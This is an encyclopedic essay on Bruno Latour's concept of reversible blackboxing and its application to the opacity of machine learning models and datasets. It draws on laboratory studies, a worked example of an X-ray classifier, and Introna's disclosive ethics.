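# Latour's reversible black boxes and the reopening of machine learning models and datasets

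## What is a black box, and what is inside a machine learning system?

A black box is something people use through its inputs and outputs without paying attention to what is inside. Engineers gave the term its modern meaning during the Second World War, and sociologists of science adopted it in the 1970s. Calling a system a black box is now a standard complaint about machine learning, the family of methods in which a computer derives its rules from examples. The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour (1947–2022) focused on blackboxing, the process by which people come to take a working fact or machine for granted and stop noticing the work and parts behind it. In 1999 he described the process in seven steps and called it reversible blackboxing because a crisis can make it run backwards. The idea is relevant to machine learning because many people now rely on trained models whose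 data and inner workings they have never examined but may one day need to.

### The engineer's box

The black box was originally a practical problem. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, engineers working on radar during the war housed amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled cases. Someone could apply a voltage at one end of a case, measure the output at the other, and try to work out what was inside. Sometimes there was good reason not to open the device. When a secret, sealed bomb-sight failed, for example, someone had to decide from the outside whether to repair or scrap it.

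Cybernetics, the postwar study of control and feedback in machines and living things, turned the black box into a general method of investigation. The investigator decides what will count as input and output, varies the input, records the output, and looks for regularities good enough to predict from. But many different circuits can produce the same pairs of inputs and outputs, so the investigator cannot determine what is in the box from a record of its behaviour, however long.

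Engineers also used the term for a drawing shortcut. *Unknowing Algorithms*, by Paßmann and Boersma, quotes the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who explained in 1972 that engineers sketching a complicated machine draw one box in place of many parts and label it with what the parts are supposed to do. For Bateson, a black box was a "conventional agreement" among researchers about where explanation may stop. Programmers make such agreements daily when they build on libraries of other people's code without reading them. Jarke and Heuer (2024), in *Reassembling the Black Box of Machine Learning*, point out that nobody could develop a complex system otherwise.

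### Latour and the mass spectrometer

Sociologists first used the term to criticize their own field. In 1972 Richard Whitley complained of "black boxism", meaning that his colleagues studied what went into science and what came out, but treated the work in between as off limits. The remedy was to watch scientists at work in a laboratory. Latour began doing this in October 1975, when he arrived at the Salk Institute in San Diego with, by his own later account, no knowledge of science. He stayed for nearly two years among researchers who were isolating hormones from brain tissue, and wrote up the visit with the sociologist Steve Woolgar.

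In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar (1979) observed that once a machine had produced a curve or a sheet of figures, everyone discussed the curve and forgot the weeks of technicians' work behind it. They also noticed how much earlier science was built into the machines. A researcher they call Albert knew only the general principles of spin theory, yet he could check a compound's purity on a spectrometer that embodied some twenty years of basic physics.

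Latour and Woolgar's best example is the mass spectrometer, which helps identify a substance by sorting its electrically charged fragments by mass. The laboratory was trying to determine the structure of TRF, a substance from the brain that acts on the pituitary gland. A scientist who showed a slide from thin-layer chromatography, a simpler way of separating chemicals, could expect ten chemists to stand up and say that it proved nothing. When a researcher named Burgus showed results from the mass spectrometer, it was very hard to object. The instrument relied on physics that was about fifty years old, and anyone who disputed the result would have had to dispute the physics too. In a note to *Laboratory Life*, Latour and Woolgar grant that a challenge remains possible in principle, but it is so difficult that nobody makes one in practice, except perhaps during a scientific revolution.

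Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020) retell the case with a different emphasis in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*. In their version, laboratory workers trust the spectrometer to turn samples into signals until it produces a drastically unexpected result. The result might be a machine fault or a discovery, and the staff have to open the box to find out which. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Latour and Woolgar explain that the box normally stays shut because questioning it takes considerable resources, while Geiger and colleagues describe the sort of occasion on which someone decides to commit them.

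Callon and Latour (1981) gave a more general definition two years after the laboratory book, in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan*, which tries to explain how small actors become large ones without assuming in advance who is large and who is small. A black box contains "that which no longer needs to be reconsidered", and its contents have become "a matter of indifference" (quoted in Jarke and Heuer). The definition covers habits of thought and settled facts as well as machines, and the contents need not be hidden. Latour (1987) opens *Science in Action* with a programmer at the Institut Pasteur in Paris who switches on his computer one morning in October 1985 and calls up a picture of the DNA double helix. He can use both the computer and the double helix without going back over how anyone arrived at either.

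The 1981 essay also laid the basis for actor-network theory, the approach that Latour developed with Michel Callon, Madeleine Akrich, John Law and others. Its practitioners follow everything that makes a difference to a course of action, whether person, instrument or document, and trace how these things come to hold together. Latour calls each of them an actant. In the argument over TRF, the spectrometer is an actant just as Burgus is, and a black box forms when many actants come to count as one. Latour was never satisfied with the approach's name. Lezaun, in *Actor-Network Theory*, recalls a 1997 lecture in which Latour listed four things wrong with it: the word actor, the word network, the word theory and the hyphen. Philosophers such as John Searle have objected more seriously to Latour's claim that scientists construct the facts they report. The account of the spectrometer doesn't depend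 on that claim, only on the observation that people stop checking what has become too expensive or too tedious to check.

### Two senses of "black box"

Geiger and colleagues distinguish two senses of "black box". In the sense more common in debates about machine learning, a system is a black box because even experts who have the training data and the code find it difficult to understand why it made a given decision. In the sense that comes from Latour and Woolgar, a system is a black box because the people who work with it take it for granted.

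The second of these describes a relation between people and a thing. The same spectrometer can be a black box one day and an open question the next, without any change to the instrument. Geiger and colleagues therefore don't object to black boxes as such, and prefer to ask who gets to be sceptical and who has to suspend disbelief. Some boxes may even work better closed. Paßmann and Boersma cite the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina on heart surgeons who insist on being present when a colleague removes the donor heart. The surgeons can't say exactly what they learn by seeing and feeling the heart, but they all agree that doing so is necessary.

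A widely used classification of opacity, the condition of a system whose workings someone cannot follow, comes from an article that Jenna Burrell published in 2016. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) sets out her three kinds:

- Secrecy. A company or a state hides the system on purpose, to protect itself or, in the worse case, to deceive.
- Lack of technical skill. Reading and writing code is a specialist's trade, and most people never learned it.
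- The way the algorithms work at scale. The system optimises over a very large number of variables at once, and human reasoning does not work like that.

Only the third kind closely matches what experts mean by "black box". Disclosure could end secrecy, and training or a hired specialist can make up for lack of skill. But the boundary between the second and third kinds is not sharp. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent to understand a machine in principle but cannot in practice, because it has too many connections for anyone to go through. The third kind also includes more than one difficulty. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty of understanding what a network has learned from that of understanding how it learned it.

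The list omits Latour's sense of a black box. A hospital could publish a simple scoring rule that every nurse understands, and nobody might ask for ten years whether it was still right. A doctor may also distrust a neural network every day without getting any closer to understanding how it works. Better explanations would help the doctor, but the scoring rule would still go unexamined until someone had a reason to check it.

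The metaphor has another drawback. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) observes that people use "black box" both to say that we do not know how a system works and to make the political criticism that our ignorance blocks public scrutiny. Both uses present the algorithm as a sealed object, separate from the people around it. That picture is hard to maintain when one follows a system from its data to its use.

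### From an archive of X-rays to a prediction

Suppose a hospital wants software that flags chest X-rays showing signs of pneumonia. The example is imaginary and its numbers are round, but it has the same stages as any supervised system, which learns from examples that someone has already labeled with the right answer. Jarke and Heuer borrow a similar sequence from the legal scholar Michael Veale.

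To collect the data, the hospital exports 10,000 X-rays from its archive. The choice of archive determines whose lungs are in the data and which scanners took the pictures.

**Labelling.** Radiologists look at each image and record "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Geiger and colleagues compare this work to content analysis, a social science method with long-standing rules. The project's organisers write definitions with examples of borderline cases and train the labellers. Several people then independently label at least some of the same items, someone calculates how often they agree, and the group settles disagreements by vote or discussion. Labelling also involves a less visible decision about whether the label records what a radiologist saw in the image or what a laboratory test later confirmed. A system that learns from the radiologists' readings will copy their mistakes along with their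 skill.

To prepare the X-rays, a developer discards blurred images and shrinks the rest to a standard size. At 224 by 224 pixels, each image becomes a list of 50,176 brightness values.

**Training and test split.** The developer sets aside 2,000 images as test data and keeps 8,000 as training data, which the algorithm will use to fit the model. Testing on images that weren't used for fitting shows whether the model has learned something general or only memorised its examples. All images of one patient should go in the same set, or the test becomes too easy.

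**Learning algorithm.** The model is a formula that takes the brightness values of an image and returns a number *p* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of pneumonia. What it returns depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers that usually start out random. For each training image the algorithm compares *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 for pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and computes a penalty:

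*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the label is 1 and the model returns 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if it returns 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The algorithm then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the penalty, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. Jarke and Heuer note that the learning algorithm can be comparatively simple even when the resulting model is not.

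Training produces a file of weights, perhaps several million numbers. In ordinary software, a programmer writes rules that another programmer can read. Here the rules come from the data, and no line in the file corresponds to a concept such as "cloudy patch in the lower left lung".

When the model is in use, it takes a new patient's X-ray and outputs a score of 0.87, and the software raises a flag because the score exceeds the 0.5 threshold the hospital has set. The weights normally stay fixed at this stage. Lawyers and engineers often reduce the whole sequence to two steps, which *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) lists as training and inference.

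Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have an additional first stage of training called pretraining. The algorithm adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the fragment that comes next. Later tuning adjusts the same weights using sample answers, people's ratings of competing answers, and tasks that a program can check. A hospital that adapts such a model therefore starts from weights that another organisation has fitted to text the hospital may never see.

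### What each person sees

The doctor in the emergency department sees the X-ray and the number 0.87. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the doctor cannot inspect it, and most doctors would lack the training to learn much from it anyway. After some months of sensible flags, the doctor may also stop wondering about the software, and it then becomes a black box in Latour's sense too. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a respectable defence of this attitude by Durán and Jongsma, who hold that people are justified in believing an AI system's output if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time. But the defence is only as good as the evidence of reliability, which here is a score on 2,000 images from one archive. Jarke and Heuer stress that the data a model receives in practice can differ greatly from its training data, and a new scanner might be enough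 to cause such a difference.

The developer sees far more: the code, the test score and every weight. But the developer cannot tell from these, in plain terms, why this patient scored 0.87. The labels are a spreadsheet column of ones and zeros, which the developer is likely to take as the truth. Geiger and colleagues, who audited how research papers report their labelled data, remark that machine learning research routinely black-boxes the making of these "gold standard" datasets.

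A person who labels data knows things that the column of labels doesn't record. A radiologist who labelled the images remembers which ones could have been labelled either way, and perhaps when the group changed its definition of a borderline case. The same radiologist may never see the finished model or learn where the hospital uses it.

So the developer's daily work is a black box to the labeller, and vice versa. Jarke and Heuer find the same pattern in John Law's study of Portuguese seafaring in the late fifteenth century. Scientists devised a navigation system in which sailors put in the sun's position and got back the ship's. The sailors did not need to know the astronomy, and the scientists saw little of how their method was used at sea. The whole enterprise was a black box to the Indigenous people in the places the ships reached, who bore its worst consequences. In the hospital, the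 patient is most like them, with the most to lose from a wrong number and perhaps no idea that software was involved.

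## What did Latour mean by reversible blackboxing?

*A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (Latour, 1999) sets out the seven steps of reversible blackboxing in a diagram. It is the sixth chapter of Latour's book *Pandora's Hope* and grew out of three lectures that he had earlier condensed into one long paper, *On Technical Mediation* (Latour, 1994).

The word "reversible" describes the process of blackboxing, not a type of box. For Latour, the same object can be closed and reopened more than once. According to the glossary of *Pandora's Hope*, success pushes objects towards closure, because the better science and technology work, the less people see of them.

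### The overhead projector

Latour's example is a lecture with an overhead projector, which uses a lamp and lens to project the image of a transparent sheet onto a wall. While the projector works, the audience looks at the image, and for them the machine has no parts and hardly exists. Latour calls the machine at this stage an intermediary, meaning something whose output follows entirely from its input.

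Then the projector breaks down. A moment ago the audience counted it as zero things, and now they count it as one, a machine that doesn't work. When repairers arrive to adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, the audience remembers that the machine has many parts, each with its own job.

As the crisis continues, the repairers settle into a routine of replacing parts, a trained sequence of gestures that several people carry out together. Latour remarks that the focus is now a group of people gathered around an object, rather than the object itself. The projector has become what he calls a mediator, which nobody can define exactly by its input and output, and the lecturer who presses the switch at this point has no idea what will happen.

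### Seven steps in both directions

Latour does little more than label the seven steps, so an example helps. The windmill he discusses in *Science in Action* fits most of them.

1. Disinterest. The wind blows over the fields, and people grind corn at home with pestles. Neither has anything to do with the other.
2. Interest. Someone wants more flour than human arms can produce. Latour's gloss on this step is "interruption, detour, enlistment": a person cannot reach a goal directly, turns aside, and brings in something else, here the wind.
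3. Composition of a new goal. The combination pursues something that neither party pursued alone. Earlier in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* an angry person who only wanted to injure someone picks up a gun and now wants to kill. A miller with sails and a millstone might, less alarmingly, want the whole village's corn.
4. Obligatory passage point. This is a place that others have to go through to get what they want. Once the villagers cannot compete with the mill, they bring their corn to it. If they still prefer their pestles, Latour adds, a law can forbid grinding at home.
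5. Alignment. The parts have to hold one another in place. A shifting wind would tear the sails off a fixed mill, so the builder separates the top from the tower and lets it turn, at the price of more cranks and wheels.
6. Blackboxing. The parts now act as one without constant supervision. Latour's clearest case is an early steam engine. A worker had to open and close its valve at every stroke, until a mechanic linked the valve to the piston and the piston's own movement did the job.
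7. Punctualization. The whole assembly counts as a single point. People say "the mill" and think about bread. Soon afterwards, Latour writes, the unit counts for nothing.

"Blackboxing" is the name of both the sixth step and the whole process, which is rather confusing. Most histories also don't follow the steps so neatly. In *Science in Action*, the builder first makes the top of the mill turn, and the villagers find only afterwards that they can't compete, so alignment comes before the obligatory passage point. It is safer to read the steps as conditions that must hold before an assembly can go unnoticed than as a chronological sequence.

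The diagram's caption describes how blackboxing can be reversed. What people treat as one agent in routine use (step 7) may turn out to consist of several (step 6), which may not even be aligned (step 4). The history of how these agents came together may then become visible, until each is free of the others again (step 1).

An invented extension of the projector example can illustrate this too. Suppose the technician fetches a new bulb and it doesn't fit, because the supplier has changed the socket. The bulb, socket and supplier had all counted as "the projector", but now the college has to negotiate with the supplier to get a bulb and socket that match. If the college gives up, it scraps the machine, and someone takes the lens home to use as a magnifying glass. If the bulb does fit, the projector goes back from step 6 to step 7 in five minutes and the lecture resumes. Latour allows for both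 endings, since at each step things may move towards dispersal or towards a single unit.

### How many parts, and how far down?

The number of parts therefore depends on the situation. Latour says that the projector may count as one part, nothing, a hundred parts or a number of people. *Science in Action* gives another example, a huge tank that the physicist Raymond Davis built in an old gold mine in South Dakota to detect neutrinos (very light particles) coming from the sun. Latour observes that astrophysicists can treat the whole installation as one instrument with one reading as long as nobody objects. In a fierce dispute, they have to break it down into several instruments and assess each separately. The Geiger counter that clicks when certain argon atoms decay then becomes a separate instrument, even though nobody has altered the tank.

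The number of parts in a projector depends on who is counting. The projector's manufacturer lists the bulb as one part, but the firm that makes bulbs has to deal with a filament, a glass envelope and a metal base. Each part inside a black box is itself a black box full of parts. Latour invites his readers to look around the room, open every box in it, and ask how many people would appear if any one part broke. He then asks how far back in time and how far away they would have to go to trace everything that lets them sit and read at a desk, including the forest that supplied the wood and the quarry that supplied the stone.

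Opening black boxes therefore has no natural stopping point. Repairers usually stop at whatever part they can buy, but researchers need a different rule. Kuznetsov (2020) draws one from Latour in *Neural Network Nebulae*, a Russian-language article on technology studies and machine learning. If all the people in a study take a device equally for granted, its history cannot explain any difference between them, so the researcher may leave it closed. This rule is sensible for a sociologist who wants to explain a controversy, but it would be a poor one for a safety inspector, because a part that everybody trusts may be the faulty one.

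Most openings are also short. Latour explains this with the word "technical", which he likes as an adjective although he dislikes the noun "technology". Speakers who announce a technical point ask their listeners to leave the main subject for a moment and then return to it. In the same way, people open a black box briefly and then close it. For example, a maintenance man from Data General came every week to fix minor problems with the company's computer at the Institut Pasteur, which Latour describes at the start of *Science in Action*. Neither he nor the programmer who used the machine ever had to redesign it. The people who do such work are also "technical", in the related sense that they are indispensable, subordinate and normally out of sight.

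Latour also lists a less comfortable use of the word "technical". "There is a technical problem" may mean that the detour will not lead back to the main road. The repair becomes a project in itself, and the original goal may be lost. Quick closure is therefore usual but not guaranteed.

A black box also needs continuous work, and it stops working where there are no repairers or spare parts. In the late nineteenth century, Kodak promised its camera customers that they had only to push the button and the company would do the rest. Latour points out that the rest required a great deal, including salespeople, machines that made long strips of celluloid, and troubleshooters who got the coating to stick. He concludes that the more automatic a black box is, the more people have to accompany it.

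### Science before and after it closes

*Science in Action* examines how black boxes come to be closed in the first place. Latour contrasts ready-made science, meaning the settled facts and working machines that people use, with science in the making, when nobody yet knows which claims will hold up. The programmer in Paris in 1985 relied on two pieces of ready-made science, his computer and the double helix, both of which had been in doubt within living memory.

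In 1980 the computer was a prototype called Eagle in the basement of a Data General building in Massachusetts. The team's leader, Tom West, had gambled on a new kind of chip whose maker was going bankrupt. He also had to keep the software and marketing departments on his side, since either could have ended the project. Late in the project the machine still crashed about every four hours. A few weeks later it managed to run a game called Adventure, and one of the engineers declared that it was a computer. A maintenance crew later wheeled it down the hall.

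Latour argues that people can explain Eagle's acceptance by the fact that it worked, but only at the end. The machine did not work while the engineers were building it, so its working order could not persuade anyone to keep paying for it.

Facts go through something similar, and Latour calls the two directions downstream and upstream. In 1971 the biochemist Andrew Schally published a chemical structure for the brain hormone that triggers the release of growth hormone. Readers who accept the structure go downstream, to hospitals, and ask whether the substance could treat some kinds of dwarfism. Those who doubt it go upstream, to Schally's laboratory, and ask how he purified his brain extracts. The doubters had good reason, because the structure resembled part of haemoglobin, a blood protein that often contaminates such extracts. In 1982 Schally's rival Roger Guillemin announced a completely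 different structure. Latour draws from this and similar disputes the principle that a statement's fate depends on its later users, who can build on it, ignore it, or break it open and use the pieces elsewhere.

Later users can also build on a mistake. While working on DNA, James Watson copied the shapes of its four bases from textbooks, which all agreed. Jerry Donohue, an American crystallographer who happened to share the office, told him that the textbooks had the wrong forms, and that organic chemists had favoured them for years on very little evidence. Watson gave up the model he had built from the textbook shapes and soon used the corrected ones to find how the bases pair. He later wrote that without Donohue he might still have been pursuing the wrong structure.

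### What it costs to disagree

Donohue's correction took little effort because he already had the knowledge and shared an office with Watson. Latour argues that a dissenter usually has to do much more. Schally's paper drew on at least thirty-five others, published between 1948 and 1971, and a thorough critic might have had to deal with all of them. Latour guesses that about 90 per cent of people give up on a scientific text and perhaps 9 per cent go along with it. The few who remain repeat the work, and they need a laboratory to do so.

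He follows one such reader, an invented sceptic who doubts a professor's claim that endorphin, a substance from the brain, acts like morphine. The professor invites the sceptic in and shows him a piece of guinea pig gut that contracts regularly in a glass chamber. Each contraction moves a pen, which draws a peak on a strip of paper. Endorphin flattens the peaks, and naloxone, a drug that counteracts morphine, restores them. The sceptic injects the samples himself and gets the same result.

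The visitor asks how he can know what is in the vial. The professor shows him a code number in a record book, then the glass columns that separate the brain extract into fractions. The visitor objects that a fraction might contain hundreds of substances. The professor takes him to a machine that separates them more finely, where a single peak on a chart indicates a pure sample, and adds that the measurement rests on optics going back to Newton. Only two of the pure fractions affect the gut, and the laboratory has repeated the comparison with morphine thirty-two times. The visitor then thanks everyone and leaves.

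He could in principle have gone on, but every box he opened contained others that were more tightly sealed: the microprocessors in the separating machine, the gel in the columns, the breeding of the guinea pigs, the factory that produced the morphine. To dispute any of them, he would have needed equipment, skilled staff and time, in effect a rival laboratory. This regress of boxes within boxes gets harder at each level for a determined sceptic, while a repairer can stop at the first faulty part.

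Reopening a black box is not always so difficult. In the early twentieth century René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. The American physicist Robert Wood visited his laboratory and, in the dim light, secretly removed the aluminium prism that was supposed to produce the effect. Blondlot went on reporting the same results. Latour rightly comments that Wood had to confront only one laboratory, not the whole of physics, but Wood also had a good test, because removing the prism would have changed the results if the rays had been real. Latour's talk of "trials of strength" can make it easy to forget that a dissenter's chances depend on how the world behaves as well as on how many allies the other side has assembled.

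A successful reopening often replaces one black box with a stronger one, as Guillemin's challenge to Schally shows. Schally had tested for the hormone by measuring how much cartilage grew in rats' shinbones. Guillemin argued that many other substances could produce the same growth, and switched to a culture of pituitary cells. Measuring the hormone these cells released took several technicians and up to a week. The new test was harder to dispute because it relied on molecular biology, immunology and the physics of radioactivity.

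### Does every artefact have a way back?

In the caption to his diagram, Latour claims that "any given assembly of artifacts" may move up or down the steps. This is hard to deny if it means that every machine was assembled from separate things and can be taken apart again. On a stronger reading, someone can follow the steps back and find out how the machine came to be as it is, but whether they can depends on what has survived.

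Latour's text supports the weaker reading. When he asks readers to return the contents of their room to step 1, he means for them to imagine the time when each thing went its own way, and he does not suggest that they could trace it. A few pages later, he says that he relies every day on the actions of people who are "no longer here" and whose course of existence he "cannot even retrace". He adds that objects cut off from any collective life are unknown and buried in the ground.

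The method of *Science in Action* has the same limitation. Latour writes that in the programmer's office the two boxes "cannot and should not be reopened". He goes back to the time when they were still open, which he can do because other people left accounts of it. For the double helix he relies on the memoir that Watson published in 1968, and for Eagle on a book by the journalist Tracy Kidder, who followed West's team. Without such records, he could have learned much less from the two finished products about the choices behind them.

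West's inspection of a rival machine shows how little the parts alone can establish. While his team was working on Eagle, he got into a building at night to look at the VAX, made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. He pulled out its circuit boards and judged it complex and expensive, which reassured him. He also thought he could see the company's cautious, bureaucratic organisation in the design. Asked whether this was true, he said it did not matter, because it was a useful theory. The visit succeeded as engineering intelligence, but his explanation of the design was a guess that only people or documents at Digital could have confirmed.

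Repairing a machine and tracing its history therefore require different things. A technician can replace a projector's bulb without knowing who designed the projector or why, while a museum may hold the complete drawings of a machine that nobody can run because the last factory to make its bulbs has closed. Some sciences work hard to maintain the chains of records, which Latour calls circulating reference, that connect a published claim to the original sample. Most things in an ordinary room have no such records. Even a complete record may not allow anyone to go back and choose differently, a difficulty that Callon studied as irreversibility.

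The projector is also an easy case because its failure is obvious, and a dark screen brings repairers at once. The textbooks that misled Watson caused no crisis for years because nobody had tried to build anything on them that would fail if they were wrong. For the steps in the diagram to be reversed, somebody has to notice a failure and have the means to investigate it. Latour seems to have recognised that this isn't guaranteed, since by 2002 he was arguing that morality should keep the way back open, a demand that would make little sense if it were open already.

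## Why keep a technology open to reopening?

In 1999 Latour used reversible blackboxing mainly to describe what happens when machines work and when they fail. In *Morality and Technology* (Latour, 2002), he turned the description into a demand. He argued that technology and morality both upset the relation between means and ends, but in opposite directions. He rejected the view that technologies supply the means and morality the ends. On that view, people can argue about whether to allow genetically modified crops or how deep to bury nuclear waste, but the objects themselves have no moral side.

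### The hammer

Latour's main example is the hammer on his workbench. Its metal comes from ore as old as the planet and its handle from an oak, and it left a German factory ten years ago. He also links it to the forests of the Ardennes, the mines of the Ruhr, the factory, a van that sells discounted tools in the Bourbonnais every Wednesday, and the workshop of a clumsy Sunday handyman. Latour uses the term "folding" for the way all these times and places contribute to one movement of the handyman's arm when he drives in a nail.

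The image comes partly from the philosopher Michel Serres. Pranz (2023), in *Unfolding Actor-Network Theory*, quotes a conversation in which Serres asked Latour to think of a handkerchief. The distances between its points are fixed and measurable when it is spread out for ironing, but two distant points may touch when it is crumpled in a pocket.

Technology also folds actants together. The hammer takes the place of a fist, of a stone picked up outside the door, and of the long series of earlier tools that historians have reconstructed. It also gives the arm a force and direction the arm lacked before. Latour thinks this exchange of one actant for another gives a technical fold its "irreversible trace". A person who has held a hammer sees uses for it that they would not have thought of empty-handed.

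Latour suggests running the film of the hammer's production backwards to make the folds visible. This would reveal more and more past times and distant places, along with connections that the user never notices. He offers this as a teaching device, and the hammer's production can't actually be reversed. The projector's breakdown drew attention to its parts, but the hammer still works, so someone has to decide to examine how it was made.

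Latour returned to the image in *Prendre le pli des techniques* (2010), where he treats technique as a movement, a project and a pleating, and technical objects as only one of its results.

### Why technologies are never mere means

Latour denies that any technology is a mere means, one that carries out its user's purpose and adds nothing of its own. A village that installs speed bumps wants slower traffic, but nobody knows in advance everything the bumps will do. Latour says their history always fills up with disputes, which end either at the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, or in hospital. People's aims also change as they use a technology, as they did for the angry person who picked up a gun. He advises anyone who wants to keep their intentions unchanged to avoid technology altogether.

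People still talk about tools as simple means to an end because, Latour argues, habit hides the detours once a tool works reliably. Each new layer of technology also obscures the layers under it. Latour published the French original of the essay, *Morale et technique*, in 2000, just after programmers had spent two years hunting for the millennium bug, a fault in old software that stored years as two digits. He thought their search had shown the opacity of technology better than any philosopher had.

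A smaller case is Latour's desk, whose maker built it so that one drawer opens only when the other two are fully shut. Latour does not know why. He has noticed this fold, but he has no one to ask about it because the designer has gone and the firm is bankrupt, and he is not handy enough to defeat the mechanism. He has therefore obeyed it about twenty times a day for ten years, and he jokes that he follows no other moral law so strictly.

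Latour's most serious example is the electricity that runs his computer. When he switches the computer on in the morning, he can ignore the nuclear industry that supplies the power and leave it out of his description of what he is doing. Or he can think about the industry's waste, some of which will stay radioactive for centuries, and be drawn into a national argument about how to get rid of it. He compares this change to the movement of a concertina. He refuses to call the first description "technical" and the second "moral", because both describe the same apparatus.

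The claim that technologies are "never mere means" is probably too strong. Most people who pick up a hammer to drive in a nail still want to drive in the nail once they are holding it, and they would be right to call the hammer a means. But Latour needs only the weaker claim that people who judge a technology by its intended purpose will miss much of what it brings with it. For example, people who judge electricity by whether it runs the computer will miss the waste it leaves.

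### What morality adds

Kant held that people must never treat human beings simply as means, but always as ends too. Latour extends the question of means and ends to oaks and uranium atoms. An oak made into a hammer was growing towards something else, and the toolmaker kept only a few of its properties, such as solidity and warmth. Latour defines moral concern as asking what happened to the rest. In the terms he used for the projector, this concern keeps mediators from turning into intermediaries.

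Many readers will object to this. *The Public Thing* warns that a similar move, redefining the social to include things, would take away our metaphysical basis for believing in the absolute value of human beings. Latour does say that nothing exists for itself, "not even the human". But his practical demand doesn't depend on that claim. Someone who cares only about people still has a reason to ask what went into a power station, because people will live near the waste.

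Near the end of the essay, Latour writes that technology opens up detours in order to close them again, but that in morality there is "no question of a black box". Moral concern keeps returning to what routine has hidden, so when applied to technology it now takes the form of a demand "to maintain the reversibility of foldings". Latour finds this demand in recyclable products, sustainable development, the traceability of production and calls for accountability, by which he means that someone can describe the options and evaluate them. (Datasheets, which record how a dataset came about, are a later attempt at something similar for machine learning.) He also mentions the growing demand for transparency, but finds it paradoxical to look for transparency in technology of all places.

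Latour discusses nuclear waste at length, and the French debate on storing it may well have been on his mind, but in the text he does not base his demand for reversibility on that debate. A law of 1991 had ordered research into both reversible and irreversible storage deep underground, yet Latour never calls the storage of waste reversible. He cites a thesis on nuclear waste by Yannick Barthe when discussing the patience that ANDRA, the national agency for radioactive waste, needs with the villages where it hopes to build a research laboratory. Fifty years earlier, he says, the state could have treated the villagers simply as a means to the national interest. His phrase about reversibility appears a page later, in a passage about the precautionary principle, and the examples around it are recycling and traceability.

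The waste shows how hard the demand is to meet. Latour asks whether glass containers can last for several thousand years, and how far to trust a theory of tectonic plates that is barely a century old. He also asks which will last longer, the clay, salt or granite around a buried container, or the organisations that would have to watch over a storage pool for as long as separates us from the Neanderthals. Keeping the waste accessible gives later generations a choice only if someone is still competent to make it.

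Latour does not say how much reopening is enough. At one point he describes precaution as the permanent maintenance of the "impossibility of folding". Taken literally, this would rule out technology, but he cannot mean it as a policy, because he also holds that people without technical detours would hardly be human. It makes better sense as one side of a conflict that he expects to be permanent. He compares a project in a hurry to a high-speed train, and moral concern to whatever pulls up the track and brings back the forgotten sidings, so that the train soon stops. Stopping may be right for a nuclear repository, but a hospital that questioned every instrument every morning could not treat its patients.

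### Introna's disclosive ethics

Lucas Introna, who studies the ethics and politics of information technology, took the title of his 2007 article, *Maintaining the Reversibility of Foldings*, from Latour's phrase. In it, he aims to show what Latour's demand would mean for software.

Introna draws on Latour and on phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things show up in experience, to argue that people and their technologies shape each other from the start. Like Latour, he argues against the view of technology as a neutral tool. That view separates technical means from social ends, so the only moral question left is whether people put a tool to good or bad use. Introna considers this inadequate and even dangerous, because it directs attention to the user after the designers have already settled much of what matters, including what the system will count, whom it will treat as normal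 and what it will leave out. The problem is especially pressing for information technology, which increasingly organises social life and operates mostly out of sight.

Introna's remedy is disclosive ethics, a term he adapts from the philosopher Philip Brey. It rests on the idea that every design decision is a closure, because it includes some people or possibilities and excludes others. Designers cannot avoid making closures, and often do not realise they are making them. Introna treats the making of closures as politics, and the effort to keep them open to question as ethics. In practice, disclosive ethics means following a system from its small technical details to the setting where people use it, and asking at each stage what the details exclude.

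One of his cases is the search engine. Its software follows links from page to page, stores what it finds in an index, and ranks the results for each query. A ranking based on links treats each one as a kind of recommendation. Pages near the top get more visitors, some of whom will link to them, while a page that nobody links to may never reach anyone. The rule therefore helps decide whose voice people hear on the web, though it sounds like a purely technical way to judge relevance. Users are badly placed to notice this, because they can't see which pages the list omits.

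The other case is plagiarism detection software, which compares students' essays with a large store of texts and marks the passages that match. A match shows that two texts share a string of words, but deciding whether the student plagiarised also requires judgement about sources and what the student understood. Suppose two students copy the same paragraph. One writes fluent English and rewords every sentence, so the software finds little. The other is still learning English and changes only a few words, so the software flags only that student, though both did the same thing. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the software was designed to look for matching strings and some students are better than others at disguising them.

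Introna asks designers to treat such choices as moral ones while they are making them, and to leave the results open to scrutiny by the people they affect. By reversibility he means conditions that favour openness, so that people can find a closure, question it and perhaps decide differently next time. This is a more modest demand than the word "reversible" suggests, because it does not require anyone to restore an original state. It is hard to see what that state would be, since a search engine without a ranking would be useless, and a teacher who reads essays without software also has habits and blind spots. Introna's usage fits Latour's text, in which folds leave an irreversible trace and yet people should keep folding reversible. The analysis of plagiarism software shows how a fair-looking rule can produce an unfair result, but finding out how often it does so would require data on students.

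### Does opening the box help anyone?

The American political theorist Langdon Winner doubted that studies of this kind did much good. In his 1993 article, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, he accused sociologists of technology of explaining the origins of machines in detail while neglecting their effects on people. According to Brey's summary in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, Winner also argued that the sociologists studied the groups that took part in a design but missed those excluded from it, overlooked the deeper cultural and social origins of technical choices, and avoided moral judgement, apparently with some disdain for it. Winner's main target was a neighbouring school that explains technical change by negotiations between social groups, but Brey thinks most of the criticisms also apply to actor-network theory.

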